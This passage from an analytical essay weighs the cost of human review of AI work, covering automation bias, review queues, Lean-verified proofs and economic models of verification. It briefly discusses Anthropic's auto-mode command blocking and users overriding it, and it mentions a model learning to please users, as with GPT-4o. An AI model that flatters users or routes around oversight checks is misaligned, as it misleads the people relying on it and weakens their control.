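|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group answered incorrectly more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions did not come from a real AI product, so the study shows how doctors respond to advice they believe comes from one.

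AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a smaller study of a commercial tool, in which ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. On cancers that the tool missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. But readers didn't follow the tool blindly, since they were right more often with it than without it on healthy scans that it wrongly marked as suspicious. The researchers chose the cases to study the tool's mistakes, and it was wrong on nearly half of them, so these figures don't show its overall effect in ordinary screening.

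Doctors can also ignore good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 physicians on written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians.

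Automation bias doesn't appear in every setting. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a chatbot helped prepare consultations. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not, so there was no sign that doctors were simply adopting its text. This kind of test would probably miss a few serious mistakes, but the result is a good reason not to apply findings from artificial tests directly to clinics.

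*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better. AI has improved on many tasks since then, so tasks where the AI is better have probably become more common.

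The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse the studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers and measures differences in standard deviations, the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with AI would beat one without it about 65% of the time. But people with AI did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations, than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, and would beat it about 40% of the time.

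The second comparison is somewhat unfair to the teams because it uses the higher of two scores, the people's or the AI's, as the standard, and in a small experiment that score may be higher partly by luck. Results also varied greatly between experiments. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways.

In Anthropic's experiment, letting people veto commands that auto mode allowed would have helped slightly, but letting them override its blocks could have undone most of its benefit, because the testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that it blocked. In the real product, Claude sometimes asks the user for permission after a block, and Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Users might be much more careful when they know that auto mode has blocked a command,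 but the experiment did not test this.

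## How human review limits the gains from faster AI work

People spend time reviewing AI systems' work whether or not they catch the mistakes. As AI speeds up the rest of a job, review takes up a growing share of the total time.

### A ceiling on the speed-up

Suppose a programmer spends 80% of a job writing code and 20% checking it, and an AI agent then does the writing ten times faster. The writing now takes 8% of the original time and the checking still takes 20%. The job takes 28% as long as before, so it is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the writing took no time at all, the checking would still take 20%, so the job can never become more than five times faster. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If checking takes a share c of the original time and everything else becomes s times faster, then

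speed-up = 1 / (c + (1 − c)/s)

Writing code faster with an agent can also make checking slower, because the agent may produce longer changes and a reviewer who didn't write the code has to work out what it is for. If checking takes 50% longer, the job takes 38% of the original time and the speed-up falls to about 2.6 times.

| Speed of writing | Checking takes half as long | Checking unchanged | Checking takes half as long again |
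|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times faster | 5.6 times | 3.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 100 times faster | 9.3 times | 4.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Instant | 10 times | 5 times | 3.3 times |

Once the agent writes ten times faster, halving the checking time gains more than making the agent ten times faster again.

However many agents are running, a programmer who spends all their time checking work can finish at most five jobs in the time one used to take. Running agents in parallel makes that limit easier to reach, because no single agent has to be fast.

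### Why delays grow before reviewers run out of time

In most teams a colleague does the checking, so work also has to wait. In the standard model of a queue, work arrives at random and each review takes a random amount of time. The average time an item spends with the reviewer, including the review itself, is then

days = 1 / (items the reviewer can clear per day − items arriving per day)

If a reviewer can clear ten items a day and eight arrive, each item takes half a day on average from arrival to completion. The average rises to two days at 9.5 arrivals a day and to ten days at 9.9. At ten arrivals a day, the queue grows without limit because the reviewer can't use idle time on quiet days to clear items that arrive later.

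Slower reviews lengthen delays just as extra arrivals do. If each item takes 20% longer to review, a reviewer who could clear ten a day can clear only 8.3. With eight arriving each day, the average time from arrival to completion rises from half a day to three days. Sharing a queue shortens the delay. If two reviewers who can each clear ten items a day handle 19 a day from one list, an item takes about a day on average, compared with two days if they work from separate lists.

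In practice, review queues don't grow forever, because reviewers start to skim, colleagues approve each other's work unread, or authors submit less. A shortage of review time can therefore lead to careless review instead of delay, and a study that measures only one of the two may miss it.

### Review load in software teams

Software provides the best evidence because teams' tools record each step. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it joins the shared code. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions*, from a company that sells tools for tracking engineering work, summarises a 2025 study of more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. A larger study of 22,000 developers followed in Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026). Both compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use:

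| Change from low to high AI use | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +21% | +34% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +98% | +16% |
| Average size of a pull request | +154% | +51% |
| Time in review | +91% | +200% on average |
| Bugs per developer | +9% | +54% |

In the 2026 study, the median time in review rose by 442%, and the median wait before anyone started reviewing rose by 157%. The two studies cover different sets of companies, so the table doesn't show a trend. Faros suggests that merges rose by only 16% in the second study because reviewers couldn't keep up, but a different mix of companies could also explain it.

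Delays can grow this much after a fairly small increase in reviewers' work. In the queue above, if the number of items reaching a reviewer rose 16%, from eight a day to 9.3, the average time per item would rise about 180%, from half a day to 1.4 days.

These comparisons over time have no control group, so anything else that changed as teams adopted AI, such as staffing, also affects them. Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The 2026 study reports 243% more incidents (failures in live systems) per pull request but only 58% more incidents a month, which with 16% more merges would be about 36% more per pull request. Averaging percentages across very different teams may account for the gap.

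The 2025 study found no significant link between AI use and performance at the company level. However, it had far fewer companies than teams to compare, so it could easily have missed a modest gain.

Evidence on whether review is disappearing is mixed. In the 2026 Faros study, merges without any review rose by 31%. That is a relative increase, so a team that used to merge 10% of its changes unreviewed might now merge 13%. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in public code projects, the share of agent-written pull requests that nobody reviewed fell from over 50% in 2025 to roughly 12% in February 2026, slightly below the rate for human-written ones. Both findings can be true because agents opened less than 1% of the pull requests in the Faros data. The rest came from people, many of them using AI tools.

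*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a single company. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. AI-written pull requests waited longer for review than others by the same developer in the same month, even after the researchers controlled for size. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the extra time was probably spent waiting rather than revising code. The delays shrank for many pull requests after the company began letting AI approve some automatically.

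Quality at this company did not clearly suffer. Pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times their earlier level, but those that reversed an earlier change rose to only 1.4 times, so the share of changes that developers reversed fell by about a fifth. This measure misses faults that nobody noticed or that developers fixed in another way. Even so, the result conflicts with the sharp decline in quality in the Faros data.

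Developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) complained that AI-written pull requests often had no clear purpose and that their authors took too little responsibility for them. One said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another could produce five pull requests a day, but answering comments and rerunning automatic builds for all of them took too much time to be worthwhile. A third said that reviewing was "not factored into anything". If companies give people no credit for reviewing, they cause part of the shortage of review time themselves, and they could relieve it by setting aside time for review.

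### From code to released software

If human work at later stages limits output, the gains from AI should shrink between writing code and releasing a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched people who adopted an AI tool with people who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared their output about five to seven months after adoption. The figures below add up the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

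| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

People often adopt a tool when they are about to get busy, so their activity could rise even without it. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on a paid GitHub subscription without AI features. Activity jumped at first but soon fell back to about its previous level, whereas the gains from AI tools lasted.

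They then estimated how well extra code makes up for a fixed amount of human effort at the next stage. With their best-fitting values, multiplying the output of one stage by A multiplies the output of the next by

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code increases output at the next stage by 43%. Multiplying the code by ten increases that output by 59%, as does an unlimited supply. The formula has a gentler version of the ceiling in Amdahl's law.

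Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Agents did better than the model predicts in the middle stages, probably because they also help assemble and submit changes. The researchers therefore expect that the gap between code and releases may narrow as AI takes on later stages.

The shrinking gains are consistent with a review bottleneck, but the study didn't measure review time. Testing, design and deciding what is worth releasing may limit output just as much. Some of the extra lines of code are probably padding, since agents tend to write longer code than people. Releases rose gradually after adoption, so a longer study might find a larger effect.

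Some products are limited by users' attention, which faster code review would not increase. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the middle of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings for each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. For companies limited by their own staff, Demirer advises moving people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software, as Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*.

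### Randomised trials of developers' time

Randomised trials avoid the problem that enthusiastic developers are more likely to adopt AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports on two such trials. In the first, from February to June 2025, experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%, although the developers had expected the tools to speed them up.

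That early result involved tools that developers have since replaced. A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by an estimated 4% for the 47 newcomers. The ranges around both estimates include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

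METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged others who disliked working without AI from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

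Both trials measure how long a developer takes to complete a task. The time a colleague spends reviewing the result would be additional, so neither trial measures the review bottleneck directly.

### Submitting more after dropping approvals

Approving an agent's individual actions also slows work down. Anthropic reported that among business customers that had adopted Claude Code, people who used auto mode instead of approving each action shipped about 25% more pull requests.

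This doesn't show that auto mode caused the increase. Anthropic gives the figure in one sentence, without saying whom it compared, over what period, or whether it adjusted for anything. People who write a lot of code have the most to gain from fewer interruptions, so they may have switched first. Those who switched may also have had tasks better suited to auto mode, or better automatic tests. Comparing the same people before and after the switch would give better evidence, and switching a random half of a company's teams would give stronger evidence than that.

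Even if auto mode did cause the 25% rise in pull requests, finished work may have risen by less. Developers might split the same work into smaller pieces, and somebody still has to review them. A reviewer who used to receive eight pull requests a day would now receive ten, and at that rate the queue in the earlier example never reaches a stable length. In the GitHub data, pull requests rose 150% while releases rose 30%. If that proportion held, 25% more pull requests would mean about 5% more releases.

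Customers' accounts suggest that human review moves to a later stage. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests waiting in the morning. Zhou often runs three or four sessions at once, but goes back to checking each step when Claude comments on a colleague's work. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto still checks every action by hand when an agent has access to live systems.

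Nuro's overnight agents work on tasks with a measurable goal, such as reducing a program's memory use, so they can measure whether a change helped without asking a person. Someone still has to check whether the new version does everything the old one did.

### When a computer can check the result

In mathematics, software can do most of the checking with almost no human time. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively against the basic rules of logic, usually by software because there are so many steps. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows.

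On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it contained 17 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day.

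Computers did nearly all of that work. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged on the day of release that all 175,187 files of the proof compiled without errors and that an independent checker went through the complete proof in under 28 minutes. Several checkers were worth running because a fault in one might let a false proof through, and developers had found such a fault in Lean itself earlier in the year. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

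If checking falls from 20% of the original time to 1%, and everything else becomes ten times faster, the earlier formula gives a speed-up of about 11 times instead of 3.6. The maximum speed-up rises from five times to 100.

The computer cannot confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. Mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with a mistaken version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so a version stated for "natural numbers" is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

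Lean would never accept a proof of that version, so someone would notice the mistake. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally wrote the theorem for n = 4 only, Lean would accept a proof of it, and a reader who saw only that the proof had passed might believe the whole theorem had been proved.

For the Riemann hypothesis, people had done this part in advance. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

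Other results need more human reading. The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Checking them is still much less work than reading the proof. The human work grows with the length of the definitions, while a longer proof mostly adds computing time.

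A reader also has to check that the code and the paper are about the same theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. In one case, the paper claims to prove a conjecture from 1960 in full, but the code proves only a corollary of that conjecture.

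A formal proof can also differ from the written argument it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. An AI system can repair or replace a faulty step while translating a proof into Lean, so the original text may be wrong even if Lean accepts the translation. The theorem that Lean checked still holds, but the mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the written version or build on its method.

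Most software has nothing like the vetted statement in Mathlib. Tests cover only particular cases, and often the only record of what the user wanted is a few sentences in a request. For a computer to check the whole result, someone would first have to specify exactly what the program should do in every case, which may take longer than reading the code.

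## Will the costs persist?

AI work gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve, but specialists read and think at about the same speed as ever. If people must keep checking what machines produce, human judgement will make up a growing share of the cost of AI. If machines can take over the checking, the expense is temporary. Economists have modelled both outcomes.

### A falling cost to automate, a slower cost to verify

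Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost will last. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any work people do. They give every task in the economy two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

- **i** is how hard the task is to automate, from 0 to 1.
- **K** is effective computing power, meaning the computing available multiplied by the public and private knowledge AI can draw on.
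- **w** is the wage of the person who would otherwise do the task, or who checks it.
- **t** is the feedback latency, the time before a mistake would come to light. It is milliseconds for code that won't compile and years for a venture capital investment.
- **S** is the checker's experience, which helps an expert foresee a result without waiting for it.

Employers automate a task when automating it costs less than the wage for doing it. They can afford to verify the task when checking it costs less than the most anyone would pay for the check.

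Suppose w is $100, each task takes a person an hour, S is 5 and B is $200. The model then sorts four tasks into four regimes:

| Task | Cost to automate | Time until a mistake shows | Cost to verify | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spreadsheet formula | $5 | 1 hour | $20 | Safe industrial zone: automated and checked |
| Write a pricing plan | $5 | 50 hours | $1,000 | Runaway risk zone: automated but too expensive to check |
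| Fix a leaking pipe | $400 | 1 hour | $20 | Human artisan zone: done by people and easy to check |
| Mediate between two managers | $400 | 50 hours | $1,000 | Pure tacit zone: done by people and hard to check |

AI can affordably do half of these tasks and people can affordably verify half, so the difference between the two shares, which Catalini and colleagues call the measurability gap, is zero. Even so, the pricing plan is already automated and unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when the gap is zero, and say the danger comes from the share of tasks that are automated without affordable checks, which is a quarter in the example.

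If K grows tenfold, the costs to automate fall to 50 cents and $40. AI now does all four tasks, but people can still afford to verify only two. The gap rises from zero to 50 percentage points and the unchecked share from a quarter to a half. Catalini and colleagues argue that companies would use AI for the unchecked tasks anyway, because they keep the savings while customers and the public bear much of the damage.

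Verification may also become more expensive. In the model, experience (S) grows with the time people spend on routine work or simulated practice, and people lose a fixed fraction of it each year. If they spend half their time practising and lose 10% of their experience a year, S settles at 5. If AI takes over four-fifths of that practice, S falls to about 2.5 after ten years and eventually to 1. A task whose mistakes take eight hours to show would cost $160 to verify at first and about $320 after ten years, above the $200 limit.

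Catalini and colleagues cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits their worry about lost practice, but the research measured employment rather than anyone's ability to spot mistakes.

In this account, experts also speed up their own replacement, because each correction they make can become training data. Each expert still gains by selling corrections, since a competitor will sell similar ones if they refuse. Human feedback therefore lowers the cost to automate much more than the cost to verify.

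### What the model takes for granted

Catalini and colleagues take the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing as given, and they don't estimate feedback latency or experience for any real occupation. Their formula for verification doesn't include computing power, so if only computing power grows, the gap stays the same or widens. If better tools cut t tenfold while K grew tenfold, the verification costs in the example would fall to $2 and $100, and people could afford to check all four tasks. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in such tools, but nobody knows how fast they will improve.

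The formula for the cost to verify also charges the checker's wage for the whole period before a mistake shows, including time not spent reviewing, although someone who waits 50 hours for a result can do other work. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying that the checker is liable until the outcome is known. The $1,000 for the pricing plan is therefore mostly a charge for bearing risk. An insurer that pools many such risks might bear them for less, even if reviewing takes just as long.

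Catalini and colleagues assume that the cost of AI verification falls towards zero as computing grows, but they add a penalty because an AI checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. Whether AI checking helps depends on the size of this penalty, which they simply assume is large. AI judges do share some errors with the models they grade. Lean's proof checker, however, follows fixed rules, so there is no reason to expect it to accept the same plausible mistakes as a language model.

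Finally, Catalini and colleagues count a check as human verification only until someone automates it. Once a unit test can do the job, they reclassify it as ordinary execution. By that definition, verification will always need people, however little of it remains. Costs depend on how much of the economy's work stays in that category, which their model can't determine.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

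The costs of training could also persist because much of what people know about their jobs isn't in published text. An experienced accountant knows which client always sends invoices late and which discrepancies are worth a phone call, but has probably never written this down. AI companies have trained their models on most of the useful published text, which dePue puts at about 300 trillion tokens. To teach a model what that text leaves out, a developer has to buy private records or pay people to explain and demonstrate their work.

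dePue expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030, compared with the roughly $7 billion a year that vendors now receive. To get there in four years, spending would have to grow by about 94% a year, nearly doubling each time. dePue also calls growth of more than tenfold "quite reasonable", and exactly tenfold would mean $70 billion and growth of 78% a year.

The forecast rests on dePue's argument that companies spending trillions on computing should be willing to spend hundreds of billions on data, since models need both. Companies now appear to spend several times as much on computing as on data, and they may have good reasons to continue. The $100 billion would also pay for licensed datasets and projects such as scanning books, so only part of it would pay for new human judgement.

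dePue is confident that today's models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming if they had equally good training data. Mercor's success in training an open model on professional tasks is some support for this. But programming also has automatic checks, and more legal documents wouldn't give lawyers' work the same advantage.

### Why the last few percent can be worth so much

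For work that AI has nearly mastered, dePue argues that data gains value as models improve, even though each new dataset fixes fewer mistakes. The argument uses what economists call O-ring logic, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. When one faulty part can ruin the whole, it is worth paying a lot to make the last part reliable.

Suppose an AI system prepares a million payslips a month and gets 1% of them wrong. Nobody knows which ones, so people check them all. At two minutes each and $30 an hour, this costs $1 million a month, and correcting the 10,000 faulty payslips at ten minutes each costs another $50,000. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% saved only $50,000 a month, because people still had to check everything. Raising it from 99% to 100% would save $1.05 million a month, or 21 times as much. A $5 million dataset that achieved this would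 pay for itself in under five months.

This works only if the employer can be confident that the errors have gone. No dataset guarantees perfect accuracy, and establishing that a system makes fewer than one error in 100,000 takes a lot of checking. The last 1% of accuracy is also worth much less if the system can flag doubtful payslips. People could then check only those 20,000 payslips, for $20,000 a month. Better flagging may therefore achieve the same saving for less money than more expert data would.

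### Learning from fewer examples

Developers need so much data because their models learn slowly from it. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens gets 500,000 times as much data as a person. Even after models have learned the basics, they need more teaching than people do to learn a new skill. An experienced programmer doesn't need 100 teachers to learn a new language, but Patel says that each skill developers add to a model takes at least hundreds of experts writing examples and grading rules.

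Bigger models learn somewhat more from the same data, but Patel argues that size alone can't close the gap. In the standard formula for how language models improve, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, one part of the error depends on the model's size and another on the amount of data:

error = E + a / N^0.34 + b / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, a and b are constants. When a developer divides its computing sensibly between model size and data, limits on each account for roughly half of the error that can be reduced. An infinitely large model would eliminate the half due to size. Using a tenth as much data would then roughly double the half due to data, because 10^0.28 is 1.9, and return the error to about its old level. That tenfold saving is large, but far smaller than a factor of 500,000. New training methods could follow a different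 formula, so this limit applies to making today's models bigger, not to AI in general.

A breakthrough in learning efficiency would greatly reduce the number of examples developers have to buy, but as dePue points out, it wouldn't supply facts that exist only in someone's head. A reader commenting on dePue's essay suggested that models could learn those on the job, inside the company that owns the private data. The company would then not have to sell its knowledge to an AI developer, which it might well refuse to do because its competitors could use the resulting model. Employees would still supply feedback by correcting the model's work as part of their normal jobs, so the developer's bill would fall by more than the total amount of human effort. Such feedback could also teach a model to please its users, as happened with GPT-4o.

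Inefficient training can make sense in the meantime. If 300 experts each spend 100 hours on a skill at $85 an hour, their pay totals $2.55 million, or about a quarter of a cent per use if the model is used a billion times. Patel compares the model to a student who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train such a student, who could work on only one project at a time, but a model can use what it learns in many places at once.

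According to Patel, AI companies plan to deal with jobs too unpredictable for this kind of training by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers find a more efficient way for AI to learn. Costs would then fall because of an invention nobody has made yet, so it is very hard to predict when.

### If computing can replace every kind of work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that human work will eventually stop limiting economic growth. Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and it becomes ever more valuable if it doesn't. Likely examples are energy production, scientific research and decision making. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or literature, can stay at the same level without limiting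 growth.

The argument's premises are that some finite amount of computing can do any kind of work people do, and that total computing grows without limit. If both are true, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, because leaving any of it entirely to a fixed number of people would hold back everything else.

Suppose each finished product needs one unit of writing and one unit of checking, and people can check 100 units a year. While only people can check, output stays at 100 however much computing there is. Now suppose AI can also write a unit for 1 unit of computing and check one for 9. Each product then takes 10 units of computing, and the people's 100 checks save 900:

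| Computing available | Output | Human share of the total, measured in computing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,090 | 8.3% |
| 100,000 | 10,090 | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,090 | 0.1% |

People are still useful in this economy, and Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than before AGI. Each check is still worth the 9 units of computing it saves. But output no longer depends on how many checkers there are.

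Restrepo assumes that AI systems need no human "input, guidance, or effort". The theory has no separate cost for checking whether they did the work properly. It treats checking as either part of a task or another task that computing can do at some finite price. This assumption rules out human verification as a lasting bottleneck, so the theory is not evidence that machines will learn to check everything. In the example, if nobody trusts the AI's checks and people have to repeat them all, output goes back to 100.

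Restrepo considers the objection that some work needs a human touch, and replies that enough computing can make up for the lack of one. An AI doctor that is always available and has the knowledge of every specialist might be better than a human doctor, even if it lacks warmth. This reply is much less convincing where the point is that a person has the right to decide, as with a jury.

Catalini and colleagues reply that people will be missed, because output that nobody has verified may be worthless or harmful. They and Restrepo disagree mainly about whether computing can supply trustworthy checks. Catalini and colleagues' model includes a large penalty for checking done by AI, while Restrepo's includes none, and neither paper measures the penalty. Restrepo also describes the long run and gives no dates, so both could be right if verification limits growth for decades before machines take it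 over.

### Rapid progress where answers are easy to check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best recent evidence on how fast AI can improve with AI's help. The evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 staff and examined internal data (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They estimated that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

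The central estimate, a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without that help.

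Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. If a shortage of human feedback were already holding Anthropic back on this kind of work, we would expect progress to be slowing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, warns that, by simple extrapolation, AI may be less than a year away from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without depending on people.

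But faster progress doesn't show that Anthropic needs less human feedback. It may have bought many more expert-written tasks over the same period, and AI may have helped it use them better. Also, somebody has already worked out what counts as success in a well-specified task, so such tasks leave out much of the human work at issue.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When the researchers had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This shows that the agents fell short of a publishable standard, but not how quickly they are approaching it. The gap could also grow while AI improves at both kinds of task.

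METR's own tests support the same conclusion. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that call for more judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers now pay experts for similar work, so these results suggest that the most difficult kinds of human feedback will be among the last to become cheap.

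Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, AI may find promising drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They would then ask whether trials could be quicker and still safe. The same question applies to human review, since some of its cost comes from rules and habits that organisations can change without any advance in AI.

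### Price, quantity and total spending

People who predict that human feedback will become cheaper or more expensive may mean the price of a judgement, the number of judgements needed for a given improvement, or the total bill. These can move in opposite directions. In the invented figures below, a unit of progress is a fixed increase in the work AI can do reliably:

| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
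| Price of an hour of human judgement | $85 | $170 |
| Hours needed per unit of progress | 100 | 25 |
| Human cost per unit of progress | $8,500 | $4,250 |
| Units of progress per year | 1 | 20 |
| Total human hours per year | 100 | 500 |
| Total spending per year | $8,500 | $85,000 |

Each unit of progress takes a quarter of the human time and half the money, but total spending rises tenfold because developers buy 20 times as much progress. Vendors could call this a boom even though developers depend much less on people for each unit of progress.

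The **price per judgement** will probably rise on average, partly because machines will take over the easy ones. Suppose people make 50 judgements at $1 each and 50 at $50, for a total of $2,550. If AI takes over the $1 judgements, the average price paid to people nearly doubles, from $25.50 to $50, although the remaining judgements are no more expensive than before and the total has fallen slightly. Restrepo's argument implies that the price of any particular kind of judgement has a ceiling, because a developer won't pay a person more than it would cost a machine to do the same job equally well. That ceiling is already a fraction of a cent for sorting hostile comments, but there may not be one yet for a difficult legal opinion.

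The **number of judgements needed** for a given improvement will probably fall. In simulations, better selection of labels already saves many judgements, and people using better models get more done in an hour. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on one task, and the result could be measured by timing the script. Open-ended work may not show the same saving, because people have to read and think about the result to judge it.

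**Total spending** is the hardest to predict because it also depends on how much progress companies want to buy. If two-thirds of dePue's $100 billion went to experts on $85 an hour, it would pay for about 780 million hours, or a year's work for nearly 380,000 full-time employees. That many professionals exist, but developers would have to outbid their current employers, and shortages in particular specialities could push prices up long before spending reached that level. Spending may continue to grow rapidly for a few years and then collapse if models come to need much less data. dePue partly allows for this, predicting that the data companies will thrive until AI developers no longer need them, and that most other businesses will also be in trouble by then.

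Spending on oversight may follow a different path from spending on training data. A developer pays for a training example once and can use it in every copy of a model, but must pay a person each time they review the model's work. The $2.55 million of expert training in the earlier example covers a billion uses. Reviewing each of those uses for one minute, at $30 an hour, would cost $500 million. Reviewing one use in a hundred would cost $5 million, still about twice as much as the training.

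## How far can human oversight be reduced?

Having people review everything AI systems do would often cost far more than training the systems, so companies and governments have to decide which reviews to drop. Some reviews cost more than they save, but others prevent irreversible harm or exist because people think a person should make the decision.

### Four positions

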